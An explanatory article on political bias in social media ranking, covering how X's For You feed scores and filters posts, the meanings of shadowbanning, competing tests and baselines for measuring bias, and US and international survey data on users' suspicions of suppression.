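# Political bias in social media ranking: why users suspect it, what audits can show, and what transparency can settle

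## How platforms rank posts and limit their reach

Political bias in social media ranking is a tendency of a platform's software to give one political side's posts more or less exposure than some neutral standard would. People disagree about whether it exists, which side it favours, and what the neutral standard should be. Large majorities of Americans believe that platforms suppress political views. People on both the left and the right make this accusation, sometimes against the same company.

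Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X (Twitter until 2023) each use a ranking algorithm, also called a recommender system, to choose and order the posts in a user's feed. They need one because each platform has far more posts than anyone could read. The algorithm chooses separately for each user, and users can't see how it chooses. Someone whose post reaches 40 people when their last one reached 4,000 usually has no way of finding out why.

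X has published a description of its "For You" feed and much of the code behind it, which makes it a convenient example. For You is an algorithmic feed, meaning that it selects and orders posts by the user's predicted interest in them. Most large feeds on other platforms work in roughly the same way, though the details differ.

### From opening the app to seeing a post

The explanatory file in X's public code repository (X, 2026, version of 15 May) lists the stages that begin when a user opens the app. The system first looks up whom the user follows and what the user has recently liked, replied to and shared. It then gathers candidate posts. A store called Thunder supplies recent posts by accounts the user follows, and a search system called Phoenix supplies out-of-network posts, which come from authors the user does not follow. Phoenix turns the user's history into one list of numbers and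 each post into another, then fetches the posts whose lists best match the user's. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reading of the code that X released in August 2026, puts the number of posts gathered at a few thousand.

A post that neither source fetches never gets a score, so it isn't considered for the feed of a user who does not follow the author, however well it might have ranked.

Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, the user's own posts, posts the user has already seen, and subscriber-only posts the user hasn't paid for. They also remove posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted, and posts containing words the user has muted. Much of this filtering results from the user's own choices, but it still reduces the author's views.

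A neural network adapted from xAI's language model Grok then estimates how likely the user is to take various actions on each remaining post, such as liking it, replying, reposting it, opening the author's profile, watching the video, muting the author or reporting the post. X names fifteen such actions in the May description, and JOPR counted about sixty predictions in the August code. The network learned to make these estimates from users' past behaviour, and the numbers it learned are its model parameters. Its predictions for each post depend on the post and the user's history, but not on the other candidate posts.

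X also states that it has removed every hand-written feature, and most rules of thumb, from the system. If so, no programmer has specified that one topic is more relevant than another. But a network trained on what people like and block can still learn patterns that correlate with politics without anyone programming them in.

### How a post gets its score

The predictions still have to become a single number, and the formula for that is short:

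score = Σ (weight × predicted probability of action)

The Σ means "do this for every action and add up the results". The company sets the scoring weights in this formula by hand, unlike the model parameters. Likes, replies and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights that push a post down.

In this example, a platform is ranking two posts for one user. Post A is a holiday photo and Post B is an argument about taxes. All the numbers, including the weights, are invented.

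| Action | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: contribution | Post B: probability | Post B: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Reply | 4 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Block author | −20 | 0.001 | −0.02 | 0.01 | −0.20 |
| Report | −50 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 | −0.10 |
| **Score** | | | **0.26** | | **0.20** |

The photo ranks first. The tax post was five times as likely to draw a reply, but its one-in-a-hundred chance of a block and one-in-five-hundred chance of a report outweighed that advantage. A second user might react to the photo in the same way but be friendlier to the tax post's author, with a block probability of 0.002 and no chance of a report. For that user, the tax post's score becomes 0.10 + 0.40 − 0.04 = 0.46, and it ranks first. The posts are the same in both cases, so a post's rank depends on whose feed it appears in.

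X's actual weights are more lopsided. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian-language report on the August release, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for sharing the post by copying its link. Blocking the author has a weight of −31.2, muting them −58.8 and a report −234. These weights led to a claim that one report cancels out 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5).

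That claim is wrong, and X added a note to the code the next day to explain why. The weights multiply the probability that this user will report the post, not the number of reports other people have already made. According to the note, as Antipov relates it, a report is on average more than a thousand times less probable than a like, so without a huge weight it would barely affect the score. If it were exactly a thousand times less probable, predicted reports would subtract 0.234 points for every 0.5 that predicted likes add. Hostile users therefore can't lower a post's score in this formula simply by reporting it in large numbers, though JOPR points out that coordinated reports might still do damage through, for instance, moderation or the data that trains the network.

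(One of X's help pages, X's *Our approach to recommendations*, states that no signal has a fixed weight greater than another's. That is hard to square with a configuration file full of constants, unless "signal" there means only what goes into the network, such as follows and past likes, and not the predictions that come out.)

These figures may change because platforms tend to adjust their weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute said of an earlier release of Twitter's code.

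### After the score

JOPR describes several adjustments made after the sum is calculated. When one author has several posts among the candidates, the first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third about 44%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Out-of-network posts keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user follows. A post with few views by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers may move up to around fifteenth place. Another step spreads out posts that are too similar.

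The system then selects the 50 best posts, 15 more than the user will get, because some will fail a final check.

This last check decides whether the user may see the post at all, however favorable the prediction. The post passes, goes behind a warning screen, or is dropped. X runs a stricter version for users who do not follow the author, with 26 extra checks by JOPR's count. One of them uses a spam detector that X has tuned to catch as much spam as possible, so it also catches a fair number of innocent posts. The reasoning is that users lose little when a stranger's post is wrongly hidden, but they have asked to receive posts from accounts they follow. The loss can matter more to the author, whose new readers come from people who do not yet follow them.

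A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, without prediction or scoring. Visibility limits can still apply. On X, for example, penalties include removing a post from the "Following" tab as well as "For You."

### Penalties, exclusions and plain low ranking

A post can lose its audience in several ways, which differ a good deal in what the platform has decided about it.

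| What the platform does | Who can still come across the post | What the author notices |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the post | Nobody | The post is gone |
| Suspends the account | Nobody, as a rule | The account no longer works |
| Demotes the post | Fewer people, sometimes only visitors to the author's profile | Fewer views |
| Excludes it from recommendations | Followers and visitors to the profile | Fewer views |
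| Ranks it low in the ordinary way | Anyone, in principle | Fewer views |

Demotion, or visibility filtering, means showing a post to fewer people without removing it. According to X's *California Terms of Service Report*, filed with the state's attorney general, the company can exclude a post labelled "restricted reach" from search results, trends and both timelines, rank it lower among the replies, or confine it to the author's profile. X can also disable likes and reposts, which an attentive author might notice. X first used the label for hateful conduct and later extended it to abuse, violent content and "civic integrity", a category that covers conduct around elections and is therefore likely to give rise to political disputes.

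Exclusion from recommendations is milder, because followers still get the post and only strangers miss it. X lists broad grounds for exclusion, including state-affiliated media, some hacked material, posts that are "marginally abusive", and posts that an automated system has flagged but no human has reviewed yet. The company acknowledges that some of those flags may be mistakes. Whole accounts can also be ineligible, for example after a recent rule violation or on suspicion of spamming. JOPR also found a filter that keeps certain posts out of recommendations to comply with Brazilian rules for the 2026 elections.

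In ordinary ranking, a post can go unseen because other posts scored higher and the user stopped scrolling before reaching it, without the platform having ruled against it. An author who posts eight times in a morning will trigger the repeated-author discount without breaking any rule. In *About specific instances when a post’s reach may be limited*, X denies limiting content because of anyone's views but lists many other reasons a post may go unseen, including the number of people who have muted or blocked the author, X's experiments, mistaken spam detection and technical faults.

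Suppose an author's posts on immigration used to get 10,000 views each and now get 2,000. Regular readers still like and reply, but the posts no longer reach new people. As Antipov observes, exclusion from recommendations would explain this pattern well. But so would a lower score among strangers, for whom posts from unfamiliar authors already have their scores cut by 25%. So would a run of recent blocks, a change of weights that reduced the reach of cookery posts just as much, or an audience that has grown tired of the subject. An author who concludes "they are suppressing my politics" may be right, but can't rule out these other explanations from the evidence on their screen, because the view count would be the same in each case.

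### Two meanings of "shadowban"

Much of the public argument about all this turns on one word, and the two sides use it differently.

In the narrow sense, a shadowban hides a person's posts from everyone else without the person knowing. Most users mean any limit on their reach that the platform doesn't tell them about, which is the sense used here. It excludes ordinary low ranking, which may well feel like a limit even though nobody has imposed one on the post.

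Because "shadowbanning" has more than one meaning, a platform can deny it and a user can complain of it, and both can be telling the truth. When Twitter began putting public labels on posts with restricted reach in April 2023, it presented the labels as the opposite of shadowbanning, according to Engadget's *Twitter starts putting labels on tweets with restricted reach*. The posts did lose reach, but the users who wrote them could see that it had happened. Twitter conceded that it might label posts by mistake, and did not promise to respond to users who objected. Fortune (2023) used a similarly narrow definition that September, when X began warning some users that it might restrict the reach of their entire account. The magazine explained that limiting visibility isn't really shadowbanning. The distinction may matter little to users who no longer appear in search or in strangers' feeds.

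In August 2026, X began testing "Under the Hood", which lets some users download a report of the labels X has put on their accounts and posts. Social Media Today's *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026) quotes X as saying that people should be able to "answer for themselves whether a platform is limiting their reach". X avoided the word "shadowban" in its announcement, as Roboin Blog's *I tried X’s official shadowban checker, “Under the hood”* (2026) noted, even though it admits to practices that most people would call shadowbanning.

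The Roboin Blog author's report, which X generated on 8 August, covered 383 posts from July 2026. X had labelled two of them as possible spam and hidden them from recommendations to non-followers, but the report did not identify them. Followers could still see every post, so this was not a shadowban in the narrow sense. It was one in the wider sense in July, when X had told the author nothing. By the end of August it only partly met the wider definition, because the author knew that X had limited two posts, but not which two or what in them had triggered the detector. In September, X extended the tool to cover visibility limits under local laws (Washenko, 2026, *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility*).

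A report on labels can show only the limits that come with a label, and some limits don't seem to have one. *Demoted, but not labelled*, Onyx Digital's independent reading of the August code, describes what happens when X's system classifies a reply as spam. Normally the system attaches a label and sets the reply's ranking score to zero. For government accounts and accounts with a high reputation score, it skips the label, but on at least one path through the code it still sets the score to zero. Onyx Digital had no access to the tool and could not tell how often this happens. If the reading is right, such an account could download a report that shows no limits for a month in which X had pushed its replies to the bottom.

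## What would count as political bias

The author whose immigration posts fell from 10,000 views to 2,000 couldn't find out why. Suppose X disclosed every label and score, and it turned out that strangers had started blocking the author, so the network predicted more blocks and the posts' scores fell. Given the same facts, some people would call that political bias, and others would say that readers had simply grown tired of the posts.

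People in this debate use "bias" in at least four senses, and a platform can be biased in one sense but not in another.

### Four tests

The narrowest test is the viewpoint-rule test, which a platform fails if political viewpoint or a label that stands for it helps determine how far a post travels. A platform would fail if its code multiplied the score of every Republican's post by 0.8, or if it told moderators to be more lenient with one party. The Texas Legislature's *Civil Practice and Remedies Code* (2021) applies a similar test, barring social media platforms from censoring users on the basis of viewpoint. It defines "censor" broadly enough that to "de-boost" a post or deny it equal visibility counts. The best evidence is in the company's code, written policies and staff messages, since view counts alone can only raise suspicion.

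A platform can pass this test and still single out a party. A rule against linking to a dozen particular websites mentions no party, but if only one party's supporters read those sites, it will catch them all the same. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) makes the general point that ignoring group membership doesn't produce fairness, because other variables stand in for it. (Nor is failing the test necessarily illegal in the United States. In *Moody v. NetChoice* the Supreme Court treated at least some platforms' curation as expression that the First Amendment protects, as Techdirt explains, though the litigation over the Texas law and a similar Florida one goes on.)

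Under a matched-post test, two posts that differ only in their politics should get the same treatment. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned the underlying idea into a formula:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) is how different two cases are for the relevant purpose, M(x) and M(y) are how the system treats them, and D is how different those treatments are. The treatments must differ by no more than the cases do. An outside auditor could gather evidence by posting many pairs of messages, such as the same insult aimed at a Democrat and at a Republican, from otherwise similar accounts.

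Choosing d, the measure of relevant difference, is difficult. A user may be five times as likely to like a post against fracking as a post in favour of it. If that counts as a relevant difference, almost any personalised feed will pass the test, and if it doesn't, nearly all will fail. Dwork and colleagues wanted the measure to be public and open to argument, and thought a regulator might set it. The test suits penalties better than ranking, because whether an insult breaks the rules isn't supposed to depend on who reads it.

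A platform fails an exposure test if its algorithm increases one side's exposure more than the other's, relative to a baseline. The test requires a record of what real users or test accounts saw, a political label for each post or author, and a figure for the baseline. It doesn't require knowledge of the platform's code or motives.

An equal-penalty test concerns removals, suspensions and demotions. Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2020), in *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation*, write it as

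P(penalty | left, J) = P(penalty | right, J)

where J is the set of things that could justify a penalty, such as hate speech. Among posts with the same J, left-wing and right-wing ones should run the same risk. To check this, an auditor needs the penalised posts themselves, which outsiders usually can't see once the platform has removed them. Someone also has to judge the conduct in each post without being swayed by its politics.

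### How to calculate amplification

Most published claims about biased feeds rest on the exposure test, and most of them report a figure for amplification:

amplification = (exposure under the algorithm ÷ baseline exposure) − 1

Zero means no change in exposure, +100% means double and −50% means half. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) used this scale, with the 1% of users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 as the baseline.

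Suppose a chronological feed has 60 posts from the left and 40 from the right, and the platform replaces it with an algorithmic feed that has 50 of each. Suppose also that the right's posts had received 55% of all likes, replies and reposts, and that the right had won 52% of the vote.

| Baseline | Left : right in the baseline | Left's amplification | Right's amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 60 : 40 | −17% | +25% |
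| Equal shares | 50 : 50 | 0% | 0% |
| Share of votes | 48 : 52 | +4% | −4% |
| Share of engagement | 45 : 55 | +11% | −9% |

All four rows describe the same feed. A left-wing critic can say the algorithm boosted the right by a quarter, a right-wing critic can say the right gets less than it earned, and the company can say it treats both sides equally, all with correct arithmetic. Even the top row can be reported in two ways, because the same ten posts are a 25% gain for one side and a 17% loss for the other.

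The result also depends on whether the formula measures exposure for individual politicians or for whole parties. In a hypothetical case, two parties have two politicians each, and an algorithm doubles every politician's reach from 50 users to 100. On the chronological feed, nobody sees both politicians from the same party, so each party reaches 100 users. On the algorithmic feed, the left's two politicians reach the same 100 people, while the right's two reach 200 different people. Amplification is +100% for every politician, but 0% for the left as a party and +100% for the right. Huszár and colleagues found a gap between parties but not between individual politicians, and they explain the difference by overlapping audiences of this sort.

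Two studies can also use "bias" for different comparisons. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) divides the exposure measured in left-leaning or right-leaning test accounts by the exposure measured in politically balanced ones. Both sets of accounts see algorithmic feeds, so if the algorithm doubled one politician's exposure for everybody, the doubling would almost cancel out. The measure shows how an algorithm treats left-leaning and right-leaning users differently, but it can't show a tilt that every user gets.

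### Choosing a baseline

Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) argue in *Making Amplification Measurable* that no baseline is universally correct or neutral, and that researchers should compare several algorithms instead of looking for such a baseline. Each of the usual candidates has some appeal but also faces a serious objection.

The chronological feed is the most popular baseline, probably because it exists on some platforms and involves no predictions. But it favours whoever posts most often and has no defence against spam, as Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) pointed out in *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?* News outlets were also far more dominant in Twitter's chronological feed than in its algorithmic one, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), so any political lean among the outlets people follow affects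 the baseline. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) found that the chronological feeds of neutral and left-leaning accounts leaned further left than the networks of accounts they followed. An algorithm that only undid such a lean would appear to favour the right when compared with these feeds. On YouTube, a chronological feed of every new video would be useless, so there is no sensible chronological baseline.

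Equal shares for each party are harder to justify with eight parties than with two, because a party that almost nobody supports would get an eighth of the feed. *ACROCPoLis* (2023), which sets out a framework for describing fairness disputes, raises this objection to a study of YouTube search, because a uniform split would oblige the site to give space to extreme positions with little public support. It is also unclear what should be equal. In *Algorithmic neutrality*, Phillips-Brown (2023) imagines a newspaper that picks one presidential candidate at random to interview, from two Democrats and four Republicans. If it draws among the six candidates, the Democrats have a one-in-three chance. If it draws a party first, the Democrats have an even chance, but each Democrat is twice as likely to be picked as each Republican. The newspaper therefore can't be neutral between candidates and between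 parties at the same time.

Allocating exposure by vote share would avoid giving a fringe party as much as a major one, but it would tie exposure to the last election. A new party would get no exposure until it had won votes, which it can hardly do without exposure. A platform's users also differ from the electorate. If 70% of them support one party, a feed that matched the national vote would show many of them posts they don't want.

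The remaining baseline is engagement. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023) describes a measure that divides each group's exposure by its relevance and compares the results. Using engagement as the measure of relevance, the feed in the table gives the left 50 ÷ 45 and the right 50 ÷ 55, so the left gets 22% more exposure per unit of engagement. But people can engage only with posts they have seen. If the platform had been hiding a party's posts, they would have earned few likes, so few views would count as fair under this baseline. Bots and organised supporters can also inflate engagement.

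A platform that ranks strictly by predicted engagement won't match this baseline, because readers pay much more attention to the top of a list. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) gives the example of six job applicants, three men with relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 and three women with 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. When they are ranked in that order, a standard formula for how attention falls off down a list gives the men an average exposure of 0.71 and the women 0.39, although their average relevance differs by only 0.03. (The paper gives the women's shortfall as 30%, which seems to be roughly the difference between the averages. As a proportion it is 45%.) Two parties whose posts are almost equally engaging could end up with just as large a gap in exposure.

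### Equal treatment and equal outcomes

When two groups behave differently, a difference in how often they are suspended may reflect their behavior rather than political bias. Counting suspensions does seem to avoid the baseline problem, since an account is either suspended or not.

Suppose two political groups, A and B, have 10,000 accounts each, and 4% of the accounts in A break a rule, compared with 2% in B. A platform that catches every offender and nobody else will suspend 400 accounts in A and 200 in B, so equal treatment produces twice as many suspensions in A. To make the outcomes equal, the platform could leave half of A's offenders unpunished or suspend 200 accounts in B that had not broken the rule. Either way, it would be treating people differently for the same conduct.

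Real enforcement makes mistakes, but they don't remove the conflict. Let h be the chance that the platform penalises an offender and f the chance that it penalises an innocent user, with both chances the same for the two groups. Then the gap between the groups' penalty rates is

(4% − 2%) × (h − f)

which is zero only if h equals f, meaning that penalties have nothing to do with conduct. With h at 80% and f at 1%, the platform penalises 416 accounts in A and 258 in B.

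The platform penalises 416 people in A, of whom 96 (23%) are innocent, and 258 in B, of whom 98 (38%) are innocent. People in A can rightly complain that they are penalised 1.6 times as often, and people in B that their penalties are more likely to be wrong, even though the platform applies one rule identically to everyone. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a general result of this type for systems that score people by risk. No such system can meet three reasonable requirements at once unless the groups offend at equal rates or its predictions are perfect. The requirements are that a score should mean the same thing in both groups, that offenders should average the same score in both, and that innocent people should too.

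Jiang and colleagues found the conflict in real data. They checked which of 84,068 comments on 258 political YouTube videos had disappeared between January and June 2018. Comments under right-leaning videos were more likely to have gone. But those comments also contained more swearing, and the videos had drawn more dislikes, which may bring more reports. Once the researchers compared comments that were alike in these and several other respects, the difference was no longer significant. YouTube's moderation failed a test of equal outcomes and passed a test of equal treatment. (The political label belonged to the video and not to the person commenting, so the study shows only indirectly how conservatives themselves fared.)

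What counts as bias then depends on what goes into J. In *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship* (Jackson, 2025), a collection of fourteen replies from scholars, the usual explanation for the heavier moderation of conservatives is that they share more misinformation. But Joshua Tucker and Zeve Sanderson, who run a research centre at New York University, point out that if the people who classify misinformation lean to one side, a finding of unbiased moderation may only reproduce their lean. Automated classifiers may have the same fault, since they can inherit bias from their training, a problem that *Like trainer, like bot?* (2017) examines.

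Researchers have a decent answer to the charge that raters of news quality are partisan. In a study of Twitter suspensions, Mosleh and colleagues had politically balanced groups and all-conservative groups rate the news sources, and by both sets of ratings conservatives shared more low-quality news. Someone could accept these ratings and still ask why the platform chose to penalise sharing low-quality news rather than some bad behaviour more common among liberals. The equal-penalty test doesn't settle that question because it takes the platform's rules as given.

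### How a formula without politics can favour a party

The scoring formula from the previous section doesn't refer to politics. Here are two invented posts with their predicted reactions. A like has a weight of 1.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts 1 | Score if a reply counts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing post | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Right-wing post | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.28 |

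The left-wing post ranks first at the lower reply weight, and the right-wing post ranks first at the higher one. They change places when a reply counts twice as much as a like. If posts from the two sides differ like this on average, whoever sets the reply weight also decides, perhaps unknowingly, which side ranks higher. The sides in the table are interchangeable, since left-wing posts might draw more replies on another platform.

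Users' engagement also varies with their politics. In the experiment behind *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025), far-left users had an engagement rate of about 50% and far-right users 47%, compared with 30% to 40% for moderates and centrists. That pattern alone favours both ends over the middle, and it becomes a partisan skew on any platform where one end has more users than the other.

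Researchers try to detect this mechanism by checking whether a skew remains after they control for behaviour. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) found that right-leaning accounts' advantage in Twitter's algorithmic feed in early 2023 disappeared after controls for agitating content, verification and attention from Elon Musk, the company's owner. By contrast, *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) attributes part of the skew in X's feed to engagement and part to unknown factors related to party.

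Researchers can disagree about what to control for. Controlling for agitating content seems reasonable if the question is whether the system reacts to politics or to tone. But if Musk replies to accounts because of their politics, his attention may be one way politics affects the feed, and controlling for it would remove some of the effect the researchers were looking for.

### Whether such a skew is bias

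When Twitter published Huszár and colleagues' findings in 2021, it argued that all algorithms amplify, and that amplification is a problem only if the preferential treatment comes from how the algorithm is built rather than how people interact with it. *ACROCPoLis* similarly says it is debatable whether a skew is unfair if it comes mostly from what audiences choose, because the audience is exercising its own power over the ranking. On this view, correcting the skew would mean overruling readers to benefit politicians they don't care for.

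*Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026, in a case about personalised feeds for minors, a California judge similarly considered such feeds a "mirror" of users' own interests, and so not speech. Platforms would find this an awkward defence, because the industry groups fighting the Texas and Florida laws argue nearly the opposite, that curation is the companies' own expression.

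Phillips-Brown thinks the defence works only in part. He writes mainly about search engines but extends the argument to feeds. He grants that a system with no political values in it is not an attempt to favour anyone, which answers one accusation. But "relevant" or "interesting" has several dimensions, and the idea of relevance does not determine how to weigh them. He imagines a P Party that ranks low because the company gave heavy weight to how well known a subject is. The P Party has grounds for complaint, since the company could just as well have chosen another weighting. A Q Party whose pages are less relevant under any weighting has no such grounds. The left-wing post in the table is in the P Party's position when replies have a weight of 5. A post with fewer likes and fewer replies than its rival would be in the Q Party's position.

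A company might reply that its weights aren't arbitrary, because it has tested them and these are the ones that keep people coming back. Even if that is true, users can object to the aim, since a feed built to maximise return visits may help one side more than a feed built to inform people. The *Ending Support for Internet Censorship Act*, a U.S. Senate bill introduced by the Republican Josh Hawley in 2019, counted moderation, including by algorithm, as politically biased if it was designed to harm a viewpoint or if it "disproportionately restricts or promotes" one. Yet the bill excused a disproportionate restriction that was necessary for business, which it defined to include any lawful act that advances growth or profitability. The exception applied only if the company had no intent to discriminate and no alternative with a less disproportionate effect. The digital-rights group EFF objected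 to letting a government agency decide such things at all.

Twitter's distinction between construction and interaction is also hard to apply in practice, because people adapt to the ranking. Stray and colleagues note that when Facebook reduced the reach of sensational posts about health and politics, some publishers turned to sensational posts about crime. If one party's politicians are angrier online because angry posts have been reaching more people, the ranking helps to explain the behaviour that produces the skew.

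Whichever view one takes has to apply to both sides. A conservative who treats unequal suspensions as proof of bias can't then dismiss unequal amplification as the public's taste. The reverse mistake is just as easy to make. In Jackson's collection, the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky argues that fair fact-checking is bound to flag conservatives more because of what they share, and in the same reply calls their greater amplification on Twitter an "algorithmic bias". The two cases may differ, but users' conduct could explain both gaps, and anyone who accepts that explanation for one should at least consider it for the other.

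Phillips-Brown suspects that every weighting will give some side an advantage. If so, no platform can clear itself completely, and a complaint has to compare the platform's weighting with another one. To show that it was in the P Party's position, a party would need to see the same posts scored again under different weights. Anyone can change a weight in a published formula, but recalculating the scores also requires predictions of how each user will react to each post, and those depend on personal histories that the company holds.

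## Surveys and interviews: why users believe their views are suppressed

In February 2024, 83% of American adults thought it likely that social media sites censor political views on purpose, according to a survey by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation (Anderson, 2024, *Americans' Views of Technology Companies*). Pew had asked the same question in 2018, 2020 and 2022.

### What Pew asked

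Pew Research Center (2024) asked respondents "how likely, if at all," it was that social media sites "intentionally censor political viewpoints that they find objectionable". They could choose very likely, somewhat likely, not very likely or not at all likely. In the table, "likely" combines the first two answers, and each party includes independents who lean towards it.

| | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
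|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults: likely | 72% | 73% | 77% | 83% |
| All adults: very likely | 35% | 37% | 41% | 45% |
| Republicans: likely | 85% | 90% | 92% | 93% |
| Republicans: very likely | 54% | 60% | 68% | 66% |
| Democrats: likely | 62% | 59% | 66% | 74% |
| Democrats: very likely | 20% | 19% | 21% | 25% |

The overall rise from 72% to 73% is too small to mean anything. After 2020 the Republican figure had little room to grow, and most of the increase came from Democrats, whose figure rose 15 points in four years while the Republican figure rose 3. Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter on the day the 2022 survey began and had owned it for more than a year by the 2024 survey. That may explain part of the Democrats' rise, but Pew asked about social media sites in general, so the figures can't confirm it.

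The parties still differ a lot in how sure they are. Two-thirds of Republicans thought censorship very likely in 2024, compared with a quarter of Democrats. Republicans also differ among themselves. *Most Americans Think Social Media Sites Censor Political Viewpoints* (Vogels, Perrin and Anderson, 2020) found that 70% of conservative Republicans thought it very likely, compared with 44% of moderate and liberal ones. Liberal Democrats answered almost the same as other Democrats.

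Pew also asked which side the big technology companies support. In 2024, 71% of Republicans thought the companies supported liberals over conservatives. Among Democrats, 50% thought they supported both equally, 25% thought they favoured conservatives, and 22% thought they favoured liberals. Since 74% of Democrats also thought it likely that sites censor political views, at least 24% must have thought this while believing that the companies support both sides equally. Presumably they think platforms censor some views on each side, or views that belong to neither party.

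Some people suspect favouritism by gender as well as by party. In Pew Research Center's 2018 survey, 33% of Americans thought major technology firms supported the views of men over those of women.

### What the 83% does and doesn't mean

The 83% may include Americans who have no complaint. Someone who believes that Facebook deletes white supremacist posts, and is glad that it does, could truthfully answer "very likely", because white supremacy is a political viewpoint that Facebook finds objectionable.

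Pew also left "censor" undefined. Different respondents may have taken it to mean deleting a post, ranking it lower or attaching a fact-check. The question doesn't mention algorithms, and some of the disputes people had in mind in the early years weren't about them. Axios' *72% of Americans think social media sites intentionally censor political views*, written when the first results came out, noted that some of the best-known accusations concerned Facebook's Trending Topics and Twitter's Moments, two small features that human editors ran.

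Pew also did not ask whether anything had happened to the respondents themselves, and it offered no "don't know" option, which would be a reasonable answer for most people. Someone with a vague suspicion and no evidence would probably choose "somewhat likely", which accounts for 38 of the 83 percentage points.

The series is good evidence of widespread distrust and, because the wording stayed the same, of how that distrust has changed. It isn't evidence that platforms fail any of the four tests for bias, since a rise from 77% to 83% could come from platforms suppressing more posts or from people merely hearing more about suppression.

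Pew's more recent surveys cover related subjects. *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much Power* (St. Aubin, 2026) found that 69% of adults thought in June 2026 that social media companies had too much power and influence in politics, down from 78% in February 2024. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that fewer people now suspect censorship, because a company can have too much influence without censoring anyone. *How Americans think about censorship of news in the U.S.* (St. Aubin et al., 2026) found that "substantial shares" of adults still think social media companies intentionally keep news from the public. They think the same of the government and news organisations, so some of the suspicion may not be about social media in particular.

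### Other countries

Surveys outside the United States show less certainty. In October 2024 the polling firm Ipsos asked about 2,000 people in each of eight countries whether various kinds of platform were systematically biased towards a political view. The results appear in the Reuters Institute's *What do people want?* On average, 47% thought social media was biased and 33% thought it wasn't, which leaves about one in five with no opinion. Belief in bias outweighed disbelief in Brazil, Spain, South Korea, the United States and Argentina, but not in Germany or Japan. (Ipsos used online panels with quotas and not a random sample, so small differences mean little.)

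In the United States, 69% of people on the right thought social media was biased, compared with 52% on the left. In Argentina, 71% of people on the left thought so, compared with 48% on the right. The more suspicious side was out of government in both countries at the time, when Joe Biden was the US president and the right-wing Javier Milei was Argentina's.

Opinions about the American press follow a similar pattern. *Americans value press freedom, but new surveys show support for restrictions in certain cases* (Noveck, 2026) reports that 64% of Democrats are now very or extremely concerned about restrictions on press freedom, compared with about three in ten Republicans, and that the reverse was true under Biden. People may well become more suspicious of whoever controls information when their opponents are in power. But that can't fully explain suspicion of social media, since 85% of Republicans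 suspected censorship in 2018 and 90% did in 2020, when Donald Trump was president.

### From a bad week to a theory

Far fewer people believe that a platform has limited their own posts. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2022), a digital-rights group, prepared a survey with the research firm Edge Research in late 2021. MediaPost's *Almost 10% Of Social Media Users Suspect They Were Shadowbanned* reports that 9.2% of social media users believed a platform had done this to them in the past year. The figure was 8.1% for Facebook, 4.1% for Twitter, 3.8% for Instagram and 3.2% for TikTok. Pew's figure for suspected censorship, from a few months later, was 77%. The two surveys asked different questions of slightly different groups, but the gap is so wide that most people who suspect censorship must be relying on something other than their own posts.

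In CDT's report on the survey, Gabriel Nicholas found that people who thought they had been shadowbanned were disproportionately male, Republican, Hispanic, or transgender or nonbinary. One party's sense of grievance does not easily explain that mix of groups.

*Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier research, that the most common way these users detected suppression was by noticing a drop in engagement, which 44% mentioned. Another 42% had looked for their posts from a second account. This second method is better for checking search results and replies, because a post missing from them may really be restricted. It works badly for feeds, where a second account could easily miss a post that nobody has restricted.

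Researchers use the term "folk theory" for a user's informal explanation of how an algorithm works. Folk theories can be correct, but people rely on them because they can't see the real mechanism. The theory a person forms depends on which causes they have heard of.

In 2015, Motahhare Eslami and colleagues let 40 Facebook users compare their feeds with everything their friends had posted. More than half (62.5%) hadn't known that an algorithm was choosing posts for them. Before they found out, they had often assumed that posts were missing because a friend or relative had decided to exclude them. Many were surprised and angry to learn the truth, although most ended the study fairly satisfied with what their feeds contained. A decade later, nearly everyone has heard of "the algorithm", so users are likely to blame it for missing posts, even when a friend really has excluded them.

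Users can also form theories about an algorithm before they have any experience of it. In early 2016, reports that Twitter would reorder its timeline set off a protest under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. Michael DeVito, Darren Gergle and Jeremy Birnholtz analysed 102,827 of the protest tweets in *"Algorithms ruin everything"* (2017). Some users expected the new system to do something specific, such as promote popular tweets, while others believed only in general terms that an algorithm would spoil the site.

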